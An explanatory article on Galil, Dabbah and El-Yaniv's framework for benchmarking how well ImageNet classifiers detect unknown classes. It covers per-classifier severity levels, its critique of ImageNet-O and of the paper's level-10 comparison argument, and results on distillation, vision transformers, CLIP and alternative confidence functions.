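# Ran El-Yaniv's framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection on ImageNet

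## Testing classifiers on unknown classes before 2022

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a list fixed before training. In much of computer-vision research, that list comes from ImageNet-1k, a dataset of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchen utensils. If a picture shows something outside the list, the classifier still assigns it one of the 1,000 labels, which must be wrong, because it has no option for "none of these". The classifier also gives each label a confidence score. A low score gives a user some reason to distrust the label or pass the picture to a person, and it is the only warning an ordinary classifier provides. Class-out-of-distribution detection is the task of using this score to distinguish pictures of unknown kinds of object from pictures of known ones.

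Ran El-Yaniv, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, Ido Galil, also of the Technion, and Mohammed Dabbah of Amazon were dissatisfied with the tests that researchers had been using to measure how well classifiers detect unknown classes. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) proposed a new way to measure this and applied it to 525 publicly available classifiers.

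A picture can differ from the training data in two ways. It may show a known object that looks unfamiliar because of snow, a noisy sensor or an obstruction, in which case the right label is still on the classifier's list and the classifier may well find it. Or it may show an object whose class isn't on the list, so that no label is right. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset for each case, with difficult photographs of known classes in ImageNet-A and photographs of unknown classes in ImageNet-O. Only the second case matters here, though the term "out-of-distribution detection" often covers both. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, use the older term in their title only for new classes, and argue that a test of new classes should avoid changes in low-level appearance as far as possible.

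### The detection task

A classifier f maps every image x to a label in Y_ID, the set of classes it learned in training. These are the known, or in-distribution (ID), classes. The classes in a second set, Y_OOD, are the novel, or class-out-of-distribution (C-OOD), classes. Since f can only output labels in Y_ID, it misclassifies every image of a novel class. For a classifier trained on ImageNet-1k, the obvious source of novel classes is ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that contains ImageNet-1k and has about 21,000 classes and 14 million images.

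A confidence function, written κ, takes an image, the predicted label and the classifier, and returns a score that is higher for predictions that deserve more trust. The usual choice is the softmax response. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax operation exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives 1,000 positive numbers that add up to 1. The softmax response is the largest of these numbers, which is the one for the predicted label.

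Softmax responses can be used for detection even if they aren't accurate probabilities, as long as they rank inputs in the right order. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average softmax response of 91%. That is absurd as a probability, but real digits mostly got higher values still, so the score separated digits from noise fairly well.

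The standard measure of that separation is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot, but the quantity has a simpler reading, which Galil and colleagues take as their definition of detection performance. Draw one novel image x₁ and one known image x₂ at random. Then

AUROC = Pr[κ(x₁) < κ(x₂)],

the probability that the known image gets the higher confidence. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

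Suppose three known images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two novel images score 0.7 and 0.3. The known image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, the exception being 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a deployed system needs one. Many papers therefore also report the false positive rate (FPR) at a 95% true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of novel images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. In the example, keeping all three known images requires setting the threshold at 0.6, which also lets through one of the two novel images.

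### Rejecting errors and rejecting unknown classes

El-Yaniv came to this problem from selective prediction, in which a classifier may abstain. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f predicts and g decides whether to accept the prediction. Coverage is the share of inputs that g accepts, risk is the average loss on those inputs, and the two trade off. They point out that a threshold on confidence, which they call the common heuristic, is not the best rule for avoiding all error in their idealised setting, but it turned out to work well in practice. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to deep networks. Their algorithm uses labelled images to choose a threshold that keeps the error below a target with high probability. On ImageNet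 they could guarantee, with probability 99.9%, that the right label would be missing from the top five guesses on at most 2% of accepted images, while accepting almost 60% of all images.

That guarantee assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the images used to set the threshold, and novel classes break this assumption. For example, a threshold might accept 60% of known images, with a 2% error rate among those accepted. If 100 of 1,000 incoming images are novel, the system accepts 540 of the 900 known images and gets about 11 of them wrong. If 30 of the novel images also pass, all 30 are errors, and the error rate among accepted images rises to about 7%. Measurements on known classes would not have revealed how many novel images to expect above the threshold.

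In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished two tasks, predicting whether a classifier has made a mistake and detecting an input from a different distribution. The same score is usually used for both. The first task has its own version of the AUROC, called ID ranking or ID AUROC, which is the probability that a correct prediction gets higher confidence than an incorrect one when both images come from known classes. A classifier could do this well, giving low scores when it confuses two similar breeds of dog, and still give a high score to an animal it never learned.

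Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022) first studied uncertainty on known and unknown classes together in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, calling the first kind "internal" and the second "external". They later split that preprint into two papers. The framework paper covers unknown classes, and a companion paper on 523 classifiers, *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), covers known ones.

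### Small datasets and unlike images

Testing detection requires images of novel classes, and for years researchers took them from other available datasets. Hendrycks and Gimpel set the pattern by training a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and testing it on photographs of scenes from the SUN database. The softmax response, also called the maximum softmax probability, reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the scenes and 0.97 on random noise. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), earlier work had often relied on poor or proprietary data, and repurposing public datasets made evaluation much easier. The survey still described this score as a general baseline that was hard to beat.

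A detector can score well on such tests without recognising that the subject is new. A photograph of a landscape also differs from a tiny picture of a frog in framing, texture and colour, and the detector may be responding to any of these. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that simple local statistics of the image are enough to identify some of these test sets. Vaze and colleagues criticised a popular test in which a classifier learns four CIFAR-10 classes, for example airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and then has to reject images of things such as bees and porcupines. They argued that with so few known classes, nobody can tell whether the classifier responds to the new kind of object or to some low-level difference between the pictures. Galil and colleagues wrote that small test sets that don't resemble the training data are easy and make detectors look better than they are.

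Tests on the small datasets were easy partly because the novel images were unlike the known classes, but the number of known classes also matters a great deal. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) trained the same architecture on random subsets of ImageNet-1k and measured how well the softmax response detected novel images as they added classes. The FPR at 95% TPR rose from 17.34% with 50 known classes to 76.94% with all 1,000. The novel images weren't closely related to the known classes. They were plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and close-ups of textures, chosen to show concepts that ImageNet-1k lacks. The softmax response got an AUROC of about 0.88 on the plants and 0.74 on the textures. A classifier with 1,000 labels seems to have many more ways to match an irrelevant image confidently. Results from ten-class datasets are therefore a poor guide to how ImageNet classifiers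 perform.

Two groups instead drew their novel classes from the larger ImageNet collection, which keeps the style of photograph roughly constant while the subject changes. The results were ImageNet-O and the ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, by Vaze and colleagues. The latter has an "Easy" and a "Hard" set, each with 1,000 novel classes and 50,000 images. ImageNet arranges its classes in a tree by meaning, so the distance between two classes is the length of the path between them. Vaze and colleagues added up each candidate class's distances to all 1,000 known classes, then took the Easy set from the candidates with the largest totals and the Hard set from those with the smallest. With the largest logit as the confidence score, the AUROC of a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, fell from 0.787 on the Easy set to 0.728 on the Hard set. The number of novel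 classes mattered far less than the choice of classes, since going from 1,000 random classes to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.006.

That is already a graded test, though a coarse one. Its grades are the same for every classifier, and they depend on meaning, which only roughly matches visual similarity. The framework paper doesn't discuss or cite this test. It criticizes ImageNet-O instead.

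### ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues described ImageNet-O as, to their knowledge, the first out-of-distribution dataset made for ImageNet classifiers. To select its 2,000 images, they removed everything in ImageNet-1k from the full ImageNet collection (ImageNet-22K in their paper) and ran a ResNet-50 on the rest. They kept the images to which the network gave a known label with high confidence, then chose clear, good-quality pictures from these by hand. Graduate students memorised the classes beforehand so they could exclude pictures that also showed something from a known class.

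The known classes in the test are a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k. Each has 50 test images, so there are 10,000 known images and 2,000 novel ones. The researchers scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), for which chance is the share of novel images, about 16.67%. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly below chance. The best network they compared, a vision transformer (a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches), scored 24.8%.

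Galil and colleagues have two objections. The first is that ImageNet-O has a single level of difficulty, because its selection rule keeps only the hardest images. Those may well be the right cases to test for a medical system. But an entertainment app can tolerate more mistakes, and its developers might care more about how a classifier handles typical novel classes, which ImageNet-O doesn't cover.

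The second objection is that ImageNet-O defines difficulty using only one network and one confidence function, ResNet-50 with its softmax response. In a plot of the AUROC of all 525 classifiers on ImageNet-O, ResNet-50 comes last, and many of the others do quite well. This is roughly what one should expect, because the dataset was built from images on which ResNet-50 was confidently wrong. Some of these images will be hard for any network, but others will reflect quirks of ResNet-50 and lower only its score.

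ImageNet-O's images are not hard for ResNet-50 alone. In the results of Hendrycks and colleagues, a DenseNet-121 scored 16.11% and a ResNet-18 scored 15.23%, both below chance and below the newly trained ResNet-50. Their measure differs from the AUROC, so the two rankings needn't agree, but the comparison suggests that the images are especially hard for a particular trained copy of ResNet-50 more than for the architecture in general. Some of the high scores also need caution, because Hendrycks and colleagues warned that the test becomes trivial for models trained on the full ImageNet collection, which contains the novel images, and a number of the 525 classifiers had such pretraining. The objection to ImageNet-O as a benchmark still holds, because a low score alone doesn't show whether a classifier is bad at detecting novel classes or resembles the network that picked the images.

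Filtering with a different network would only shift the handicap to other models. Galil and colleagues therefore dropped the single standard of difficulty and replaced the fixed test with one tailored to each classifier and its confidence function.

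## How the framework builds a graded test for each classifier, 2022 to 2023

The tailored test began as part of a larger study, which Galil and colleagues posted as a preprint in June 2022 and later split into two papers. The preprint compared the confidence scores of 484 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, mostly on known classes, and explained in an appendix how to build the tests of novel classes. In February 2023 they posted the framework as a separate paper, with 525 classifiers and stricter rules for choosing novel classes. Both papers appeared that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, where Galil and colleagues presented the framework paper as an oral with the label "top 25%".

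The procedure takes a trained classifier, its confidence function and a large collection of labelled images from novel classes. It returns eleven sets of novel images, ranging from easiest to hardest for that classifier.

### From confidence scores to severity levels

Each novel class contributes 200 images, 150 for estimation and 50 for testing. The classifier labels the 150 estimation images x₁, …, x₁₅₀ of a class y, and the average of its confidence scores is the severity score of that class:

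s(y) = [κ(x₁) + … + κ(x₁₅₀)] / 150.

A class with a higher average should be harder to distinguish from the known classes. The score depends on the classifier and the confidence function, so the same class may score 0.2 with one classifier and 0.7 with another.

The next step is to group the classes by difficulty. Galil and colleagues wanted each group to have as many classes as the classifier knows, which is 1,000 for ImageNet-1k. But there are about 2.5 × 10^1722 ways to pick 1,000 classes out of 20,000, so scoring every group is impossible. Random picks wouldn't help much, because nearly all of them would mix easy and hard classes and have about the same average difficulty. The procedure therefore sorts the classes from lowest to highest severity score and considers only windows of 1,000 consecutive classes, so that the classes within a window have similar scores. The first window holds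 classes 1 to 1,000, the second holds classes 2 to 1,001, and so on. A list of N classes gives N − 999 windows.

Eleven of these windows become the severity levels, spaced ten percentiles apart from level 0 at the start of the list to level 10 at the end, with level 5 as the median. The AUROC at each level measures how well the classifier's scores separate the window's test images from the ImageNet-1k validation set. Both sets have 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. Validation images count as known even when the classifier mislabels them, so a low score on a mislabelled image lowers the AUROC, although a low score is sensible there.

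Suppose a classifier knows three classes and there are thirteen novel classes, a to m, with severity scores of 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.40, 0.47, 0.55, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.83. A window of three classes can start anywhere from a to k, so there are eleven windows, one for each level. Level 0 is {a, b, c}, with an average score of 0.15. Level 5 is {f, g, h}, with an average of about 0.36, and level 10 is {k, l, m}, with an average of 0.72. Another classifier would score the thirteen classes differently. It might rank m in the middle, in which case its level 10 would be a different set of classes.

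Neighbouring levels in this example share two of their three classes. On ImageNet, the overlap depends on the number of novel classes, because eleven windows of 1,000 need at least 11,000 classes to avoid overlapping. In the 2022 preprint, Galil and colleagues had 12,563 classes left after filtering, and therefore 11,564 windows. Neighbouring levels started about 1,156 places apart, so they shared no classes, and about 156 classes fell between them. The framework paper does not report how many classes were left, and its filter removes more of them. If 9,000 were left, for example, the levels would start 800 places apart and each would share about 200 classes with the next.

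Keeping the estimation images out of the test prevents a selection effect. Each class's severity score is an average over 150 images, so it depends partly on which images were sampled. If the scores within a class have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard error of about 0.024, and some classes will rank near the top because their sample happened to contain unusually misleading images. Reusing these images in the test would make level 10 look harder than it is and level 0 look easier. Fresh images avoid this bias but don't correct the ranking. If 12,563 severity scores were spread evenly over a range of 0.6, an error of 0.024 would move a class by about 500 places, or half a window. The borders between levels are therefore imprecise, but the AUROC at each level is a fair measurement for the classes assigned to it.

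A severity level is a rank within one collection of images. Level 5 represents a typical novel class for this classifier among the classes in ImageNet-21k, and a different collection would have a different median. Galil and colleagues write that the novel classes should ideally be ones that the classifier may encounter in use, and that any large dataset will do if one trains the classifier on some of its classes and holds back the rest. The developers of an app that identifies garden plants could build their levels from plants that the app wasn't trained to identify.

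Changing the confidence function means running the whole procedure again, even if the classifier stays the same. Galil and colleagues did this for each alternative to the softmax response that they tried. Levels built with the softmax response contain the classes on which that score does badly, so any other function would start with an advantage, as other networks did against ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O. Repeating the procedure takes a lot of computation, since a single run with the preprint's 12,563 classes needs predictions for almost 1.9 million estimation images before testing starts. Galil and colleagues published their code and finished tests, using the softmax response, for the 525 classifiers, which came from torchvision and timm, two public collections of pretrained models.

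### Choosing the novel classes

The framework needs classes that are novel to the classifier. Some ImageNet-21k classes aren't among the 1,000 known classes in ImageNet-1k but still cover the same objects. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms into numbered entries and links broader terms to narrower ones. After removing the 1,000 known classes, Galil and colleagues used these links to remove every class that is broader or narrower than a known one. For example, they removed "bear" because ImageNet-1k contains "brown bear", and a picture labeled "bear" may well show a brown bear.

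The filter in the preprint did little beyond this. The framework paper adds a rule that removes a class if its object is part of a known object or contains a known object. "Pool ball" is a known class, and most pictures of a pool table also show the balls, so "pool table" can't count as novel. Another new rule removes duplicates such as "hen", which has one WordNet number in ImageNet-1k and a different one in ImageNet-21k. A filter that only compared the numbers would treat the second as a new class. Both versions of the filter also drop classes with fewer than 200 images and draw 200 images at random from each remaining class.

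Such rules can only catch overlaps that appear in the class names or WordNet. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) later found known objects that the rules had missed.

Galil and colleagues consider these rules suitable for most tasks, but they leave the treatment of lookalikes to the user. Their main example is a pair of butterflies, the monarch, which is a known class, and the viceroy, which is a novel one. The two species look almost the same, apart from a black line across the viceroy's hindwing, and every classifier in the study labelled more than half of the viceroy pictures as monarchs. In the preprint, they also show a less understandable mistake, in which 105 classifiers labelled one viceroy picture as a fox squirrel.

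By default, the framework keeps such animals in the test as extremely hard novel classes, because an expert could tell them apart. Whether that is reasonable depends on the use. In a survey of butterfly populations, a confidence score should help to catch a viceroy labelled as a monarch, but the same mistake hardly matters in an app for sorting holiday photographs. Catching it is also a lot to expect of an ordinary classifier, which learned to separate monarchs from 999 other known classes and may never have needed the viceroy's black line to do it.

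Man-made objects raise the same problem. A cue ball and a ping-pong ball have different uses, but Galil and colleagues think someone unfamiliar with one of the games could easily confuse them in a picture. Their code lets the user include or exclude such classes too.

These settings also change which other classes fall into each level. If a user excludes 500 classes from the top of the list, 500 easier classes move up into level 10, and the windows below shift too. Results for two classifiers are therefore comparable only if both tests used the same settings.

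### Comparing classifiers that take different tests

Even with the same settings, the framework generally tests two classifiers on different novel classes at any given level. Galil and colleagues defend this by comparing it to testing a fish on climbing trees and a monkey on swimming, so that each faces what is hardest for it. This is a sensible way to describe each classifier's own weaknesses, but it is less obviously useful for choosing between them, because both would encounter the same unknown objects in use.

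An appendix to the framework paper contains an argument that the results can be compared directly at level 10. Call the classifiers A and B. Let Z be the 1,000 classes in A's level 10 and K the 1,000 classes in B's, and suppose that A gets the higher AUROC, each on its own set. Z is the hardest set for A, so A should do at least as well on K as it does on Z. Then

AUROC(A, K) ≥ AUROC(A, Z) > AUROC(B, K),

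and A beats B on K, the same set of classes for both.

If the argument is sound, two classifiers scored on different tests can be compared on one of them, the test taken by the lower scorer. Suppose A scores 0.60 on Z and B scores 0.55 on K. Then A would score at least 0.60 on K and beat B there. But B could still score 0.80 on Z and beat A there. Each classifier would then be better on the classes that the other finds hardest, and the level 10 results would still rank A ahead.

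Galil and colleagues mention that a mirror argument works at level 0. If A does better on its easiest classes than B does on its own, then A also beats B on A's easiest classes, because B can't do better on those than on its own easiest classes. This argument also doesn't show which classifier does better on B's easiest classes.

Neither version applies to levels 1 to 9, because both depend on a set being the hardest or the easiest of all. If A scores 0.85 at its level 5 and B scores 0.80 at its level 5, A does better on its own median classes than B does on B's. But the classes in B's level 5 might be among the hardest for A, and A might score much lower than 0.80 on them.

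The argument at level 10 also has a gap. It requires that no other set of 1,000 classes give A a lower AUROC than Z does. Galil and colleagues say this holds by construction, ignoring error in the estimated severity scores. But the procedure builds Z from the classes with the highest average confidence, which are not necessarily those with the lowest AUROC.

A novel class can have a lower severity score than another and still be much harder to detect, as a made-up example that isn't in the paper shows. Suppose classifier A's scores for known images are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. One novel class gets 0.85 on every image, so its severity score is 0.85. All the known images score higher, so the AUROC is 1.0. Another novel class gets 0.99 on half of its images and 0.5 on the other half, so its severity score is 0.745. Known images always score above 0.5 but score above 0.99 only a tenth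 of the time, so the AUROC is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55.

Now suppose Z contains 1,000 steady classes, K contains 1,000 mixed classes, and B scores 0.70 on K. At level 10, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.70. By the argument, A should beat B on K, but A scores only 0.55 there.

The reason lies in how AUROC treats confidence. Write G(t) for the share of known images that score below t. A novel image with score t ranks below a random known image with probability 1 − G(t), leaving ties aside, so

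AUROC = 1 − the average of G(κ(x)) over the novel images x.

The severity score is the average of κ(x) itself. If the scores of known images were spread evenly from 0 to 1, G(t) would equal t, the two averages would agree, and the argument would hold. But classifiers often score most known images close to 1. G is then nearly flat over most of the range and rises steeply near 1, so a few very confident mistakes do more damage than many moderately confident ones, which the severity score doesn't reflect.

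For the same reason, the levels depend on the scale of the confidence function, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing κ with 1/(1 − κ) keeps the images in the same order, so every AUROC stays the same. But the severity score would become about 6.7 for the steady class in the example and 51 for the mixed class, so the mixed class would rank as harder. Sorting the classes by the average of G(κ(x)) would solve both problems. The top 1,000 classes would then be the ones with the lowest AUROC, apart from sampling error, and the scale would no longer matter.

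The example doesn't show how often this goes wrong with real classifiers. It is extreme, and averaging over 1,000 classes will smooth out many such differences. Average confidence also seems to be a good rough guide to difficulty, since the AUROC of all 525 classifiers fell as severity rose. The argument is therefore plausible as a rule of thumb at level 10, particularly when the gap between two classifiers is large, but the appendix is wrong to present it as a proof.

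The average over all eleven levels is a safer basis for comparison, and it doesn't depend on that argument. Every level uses the same known images and has the same number of novel ones, so if the levels don't overlap, the average of the eleven AUROCs equals the AUROC on all their novel images together. In that case, the levels cover 11,000 of the preprint's 12,563 classes for every classifier, and any two classifiers have at least 9,437 of those in common, so their averages come from largely the same test. If the levels do overlap, some classes count twice, and these classes differ between classifiers, which makes the comparison rougher.

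## What the tests of 525 classifiers found, 2023

The 525 classifiers came from torchvision 0.10 and timm 0.4.12 and ranged from small networks for phones to large vision transformers. The results cover the models of that time. Galil and colleagues used the softmax response by default.

All the classifiers did worse as the level rose, and at level 10 a typical AUROC was close to chance. Some decline was inevitable because the procedure sorts novel classes by how confident the classifier is about them. The best classifier at every level was ViT-L/32-384, a large vision transformer. Galil and colleagues report that its AUROC was 0.992 at level 0, 0.929 at level 5 and 0.700 at level 10. Even this classifier gave the novel image the higher score in about three of every ten pairs at the hardest level.

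### Distillation and pretraining

To measure the effect of a training method, Galil and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers with the same architecture and the same training apart from that method. This is much better than comparing all classifiers that used a method with all those that didn't, because the classifiers in the two groups might also differ in size or age. They still tested each classifier in a pair with a test tailored to it.

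One of these methods was knowledge distillation, in which a classifier (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another trained classifier (the teacher), instead of learning only from one correct label per image. For a picture of a husky, the teacher might give a probability of 0.7 to "husky", 0.25 to "malamute" and almost zero to "teapot", so the student also learns which wrong labels are plausible.

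Distillation improved detection more than any other method at most levels above 3. At levels 0 to 3, pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more, although ImageNet-21k includes the classes that the tests count as novel. Adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to fool the classifier, made no real difference. This didn't surprise Galil and colleagues, and there is no obvious reason why resisting small changes to known objects should help a classifier detect unknown ones.

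A test with a single level of difficulty wouldn't show that pretraining has the advantage on easy classes and distillation has it on harder ones. This result differs somewhat from the 2022 preprint by Galil and colleagues, in which distillation came first at every level, while pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped only up to level 6 and did harm above it. Pretraining on billions of loosely labelled Instagram pictures followed a similar pattern. The set of classifiers and the filter for novel classes changed between the two versions, so it's hard to say which change caused the difference.

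Why distillation helps is an open question, according to the framework paper. In the companion study of known classes, Galil and colleagues found that students often had much better confidence scores than their teachers. This suggests that something in the process of distillation itself helps, and that students are not simply copying teachers whose scores are already good.

### Vision transformers

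In a vision transformer (ViT), each square patch of the image can use information from all the others. ViT-L/32-384 is a large ViT that takes images 384 pixels wide and cuts each into 144 patches, each 32 pixels wide.

In the preprint, Galil and colleagues called ViT by far the best architecture for estimating uncertainty, on both known and unknown classes. Most of their ViTs had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which could have explained the result. But a few had no pretraining or elaborate image augmentation, and these still ranked their correct predictions above their mistakes very well, despite lower accuracy. Galil and colleagues took this as evidence that the architecture itself was responsible.

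The 2023 papers, which covered more ViTs, dropped that conclusion. Some ViTs, including those trained with the original ViT recipe, beat every other kind of classifier at detecting novel classes. They were also the best for their size, for example among models no larger than a ResNet-50. But ViTs from several other recipes were unremarkable, even when trained on a similar amount of data. Part of the change came from how the models were grouped. The preprint had listed DeiT models, which are ViTs with a different training recipe, as a separate family, while the companion study counted them among the weaker ViTs.

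This means the ViT architecture isn't enough on its own. It may be necessary, because no other architecture did as well, but perhaps nobody had trained another one in the right way.

Galil and colleagues compared seven ViT training recipes to find out why only three succeeded. Pretraining didn't explain the difference, since one successful recipe had none and one unsuccessful recipe used ImageNet-21k. Neither did the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The only remaining candidate was batch size, the number of images the network processes before each update. All three successful recipes used 4,096 images and the others used 2,048 or fewer, but Galil and colleagues doubted that a factor of two could matter so much.

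Their table shows two other differences that could also explain the results. All three successful recipes used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and none of the other four did. The four unsuccessful recipes all used CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another and mixes the two labels, and none of the successful ones did. The companion paper rules out advanced augmentations because two of the successful recipes didn't use them. That is a good reason to think that such augmentations don't produce the advantage, but they could still remove it. Seven recipes that differ in many ways can't settle the question, and training the same ViT with and without CutMix would be a more direct test.

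### CLIP and detection from class names

CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match images with text. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and another does the same for text. Training brings the vectors of matching images and texts close together. CLIP can then classify images "zero-shot", meaning without training on the classes in question.

For the ImageNet test, Galil and colleagues first had CLIP encode the 1,000 known class names as vectors t₁, …, t₁₀₀₀. For each image x, with vector v(x), they then computed the cosine similarity to every name. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The name with the highest similarity is the predicted label, and the similarity itself is the confidence score:

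κ(x) = max over k of cos(v(x), tₖ).

A picture that doesn't fit any of the 1,000 names should get a low score. Users can change which classes count as known by editing the list of names, without retraining CLIP. A class is novel for CLIP only because its name isn't on the list, and CLIP's training data may include many pictures of it from the web.

The best CLIP model had a higher average AUROC over the eleven levels than 96% of the other classifiers. Most of that advantage came from the lower levels, and at level 10 the model fell below the median. A comparison of three ResNet-50 networks gave a similar result. One had ordinary training, one had also learned from extra unlabelled images, and one was the image network of a CLIP model. The CLIP network was clearly the best of the three at low levels and led up to level 6, but then fell behind.

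Galil and colleagues suspect that shared words in the class names are the cause. "Monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly" share a word, and a picture of any butterfly may be close to a text that contains "butterfly", so CLIP could give a high score to a novel butterfly that doesn't look much like a monarch. An ordinary classifier doesn't use the names and would confuse the two species only if they looked alike. The explanation is plausible, but they present it only as a hypothesis. One could test it by replacing "monarch butterfly" with a name that doesn't contain "butterfly" and checking whether the scores of other butterflies fall.

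The choice of score mattered a lot for CLIP. Raw cosine similarity was good for detecting novel classes but relatively poor at separating CLIP's correct predictions from its mistakes on known classes. Applying a softmax to the similarities, or training an extra classification layer on ImageNet, gave much better separation but only mediocre detection. Softmax depends on the differences between similarities, not their overall level. An image that matches every class name poorly can therefore still get a high softmax score if it matches one name slightly better than the others, while its raw similarity stays low.

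### Which other measurements predict good detection

Few developers will build eleven tests before choosing a classifier, so Galil and colleagues looked for a way to predict the results from a number developers already have. They used Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the classifiers on two measures. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

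Accuracy on known classes was the best overall predictor of how well a classifier detected novel classes. Its correlation with detection AUROC was between 0.6 and 0.73 at levels 0 to 8, and weaker at levels 9 and 10. The number of parameters had a correlation of 0.45 with AUROC at level 5, but this varied widely between model families. Larger models did better among ViTs (a correlation of 0.91) and ResNets (0.79), but worse among Twins and Res2Net models, two families with fewer than ten models each.

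ID ranking, or how well confidence separates correct predictions from mistakes, came next, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. In the companion study, ID ranking ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. As with detecting novel classes, distillation helped most and the same group of ViTs performed best. Across all the classifiers, Galil and colleagues found almost no correlation between ID ranking and accuracy (0.03), so the two provide largely separate information.

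Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, which developers would probably be choosing from, the correlation of detection with accuracy dropped to between 0.34 and 0.43, while its correlation with ID ranking rose to between 0.54 and 0.77. Some of the drop is to be expected because the accuracies in this group are much closer together, but that doesn't explain the rise for ID ranking. The strong ViTs may explain part of it, since they are accurate and do very well on both kinds of ranking, so a single group of related models could produce much of the correlation. Developers comparing two accurate classifiers should still look at ID ranking first, especially as it was also the best predictor at level 10 among all 525.

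Galil and colleagues also checked whether the levels agree on which classifiers are best. Neighbouring levels mostly do, and the agreement weakens with distance:

| Levels compared | Correlation between rankings of classifiers |
|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0.993 |
| 0 and 5 | 0.846 |
| 0 and 8 | 0.787 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.812 |
| 5 and 10 | 0.576 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.376 |

El-Yaniv and his coauthors conclude that testing a few levels is usually enough to choose a model. This is reasonable for levels 0 to 8, where the model rankings at any two levels have a correlation of 0.787 or higher. But results on typical classes only weakly predict results at level 10, so anyone who expects close lookalikes of known classes should test that level directly.

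In the same study, most novel classes appeared at every level, from easiest to hardest, for at least one classifier. The exceptions included classes such as the viceroy, which reached level 10 for most or all classifiers. Galil and colleagues infer that difficulty is usually subjective and changes greatly between models. They may be right, but this result is weak evidence, because a single classifier out of 525 can put a class at an unusual level. The classifiers could agree closely on most classes and still produce the same result. A better measure would be how strongly different classifiers' severity scores for the same classes correlate.

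### Other confidence functions

The softmax response uses only the top probability in a classifier's output. Galil and colleagues also tried four other functions, rebuilding the levels for each.

The simplest is max-logit, which takes the largest raw score before the softmax. With only three classes, an image with logits of 5, 0 and 0 has a softmax response of 0.99, and one with logits of 12, 10 and 10 has a softmax response of 0.79. Max-logit ranks them in the opposite order, with scores of 5 and 12. It can therefore catch a novel object that has weak evidence for one label and even less for the rest. It also avoids giving a low score to a known object just because two similar labels both fit it well. But the size of the logits may vary between images for reasons unrelated to whether the object is known.

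Entropy measures how widely the classifier spreads its probabilities:

H(x) = −Σₖ pₖ(x) log pₖ(x),

where pₖ is the probability of label k. High entropy means high uncertainty, so the confidence score is −H. If the top label has a probability of 0.5, the softmax response is 0.5 however the classifier distributes the rest. The entropy is only 0.69 if the other half goes to a single label, but about 4.15 if it is spread evenly over the remaining 999.

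ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", makes two changes to the softmax response. It divides the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax, which evens out the probabilities when T is greater than 1. It also shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the probability of the predicted label. This shift is meant to raise the scores of known images more than those of novel ones. Galil and colleagues used T = 2 and ε = 0.00001, after trying different values on seven models. That ε is hundreds of times smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, so most of ODIN's effect in this study probably came from the temperature.

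Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training. The classifier processes each image 30 times, with different parts of the network turned off each time, and the confidence score is the negative entropy of the average probabilities. If the 30 predictions differ, the average is spread over more classes and the confidence falls.

For ViT-L/32-384, all four functions beat the softmax response at the three levels for which Galil and colleagues give exact AUROCs:

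| Confidence function | Level 0 | Level 5 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.992 | 0.929 | 0.700 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.995 | 0.948 | 0.712 |
| Entropy | 0.995 | 0.951 | 0.733 |
| ODIN | 0.996 | 0.959 | 0.764 |
| Max-logit | 0.996 | 0.963 | 0.775 |

Max-logit with this ViT was the best combination of classifier and confidence function in the study. But most of the other classifiers had a lower AUROC with max-logit than with the softmax response. Researchers who tested only a few ViTs could easily have recommended max-logit for every classifier, or rejected it if they had tested only a few convolutional networks.

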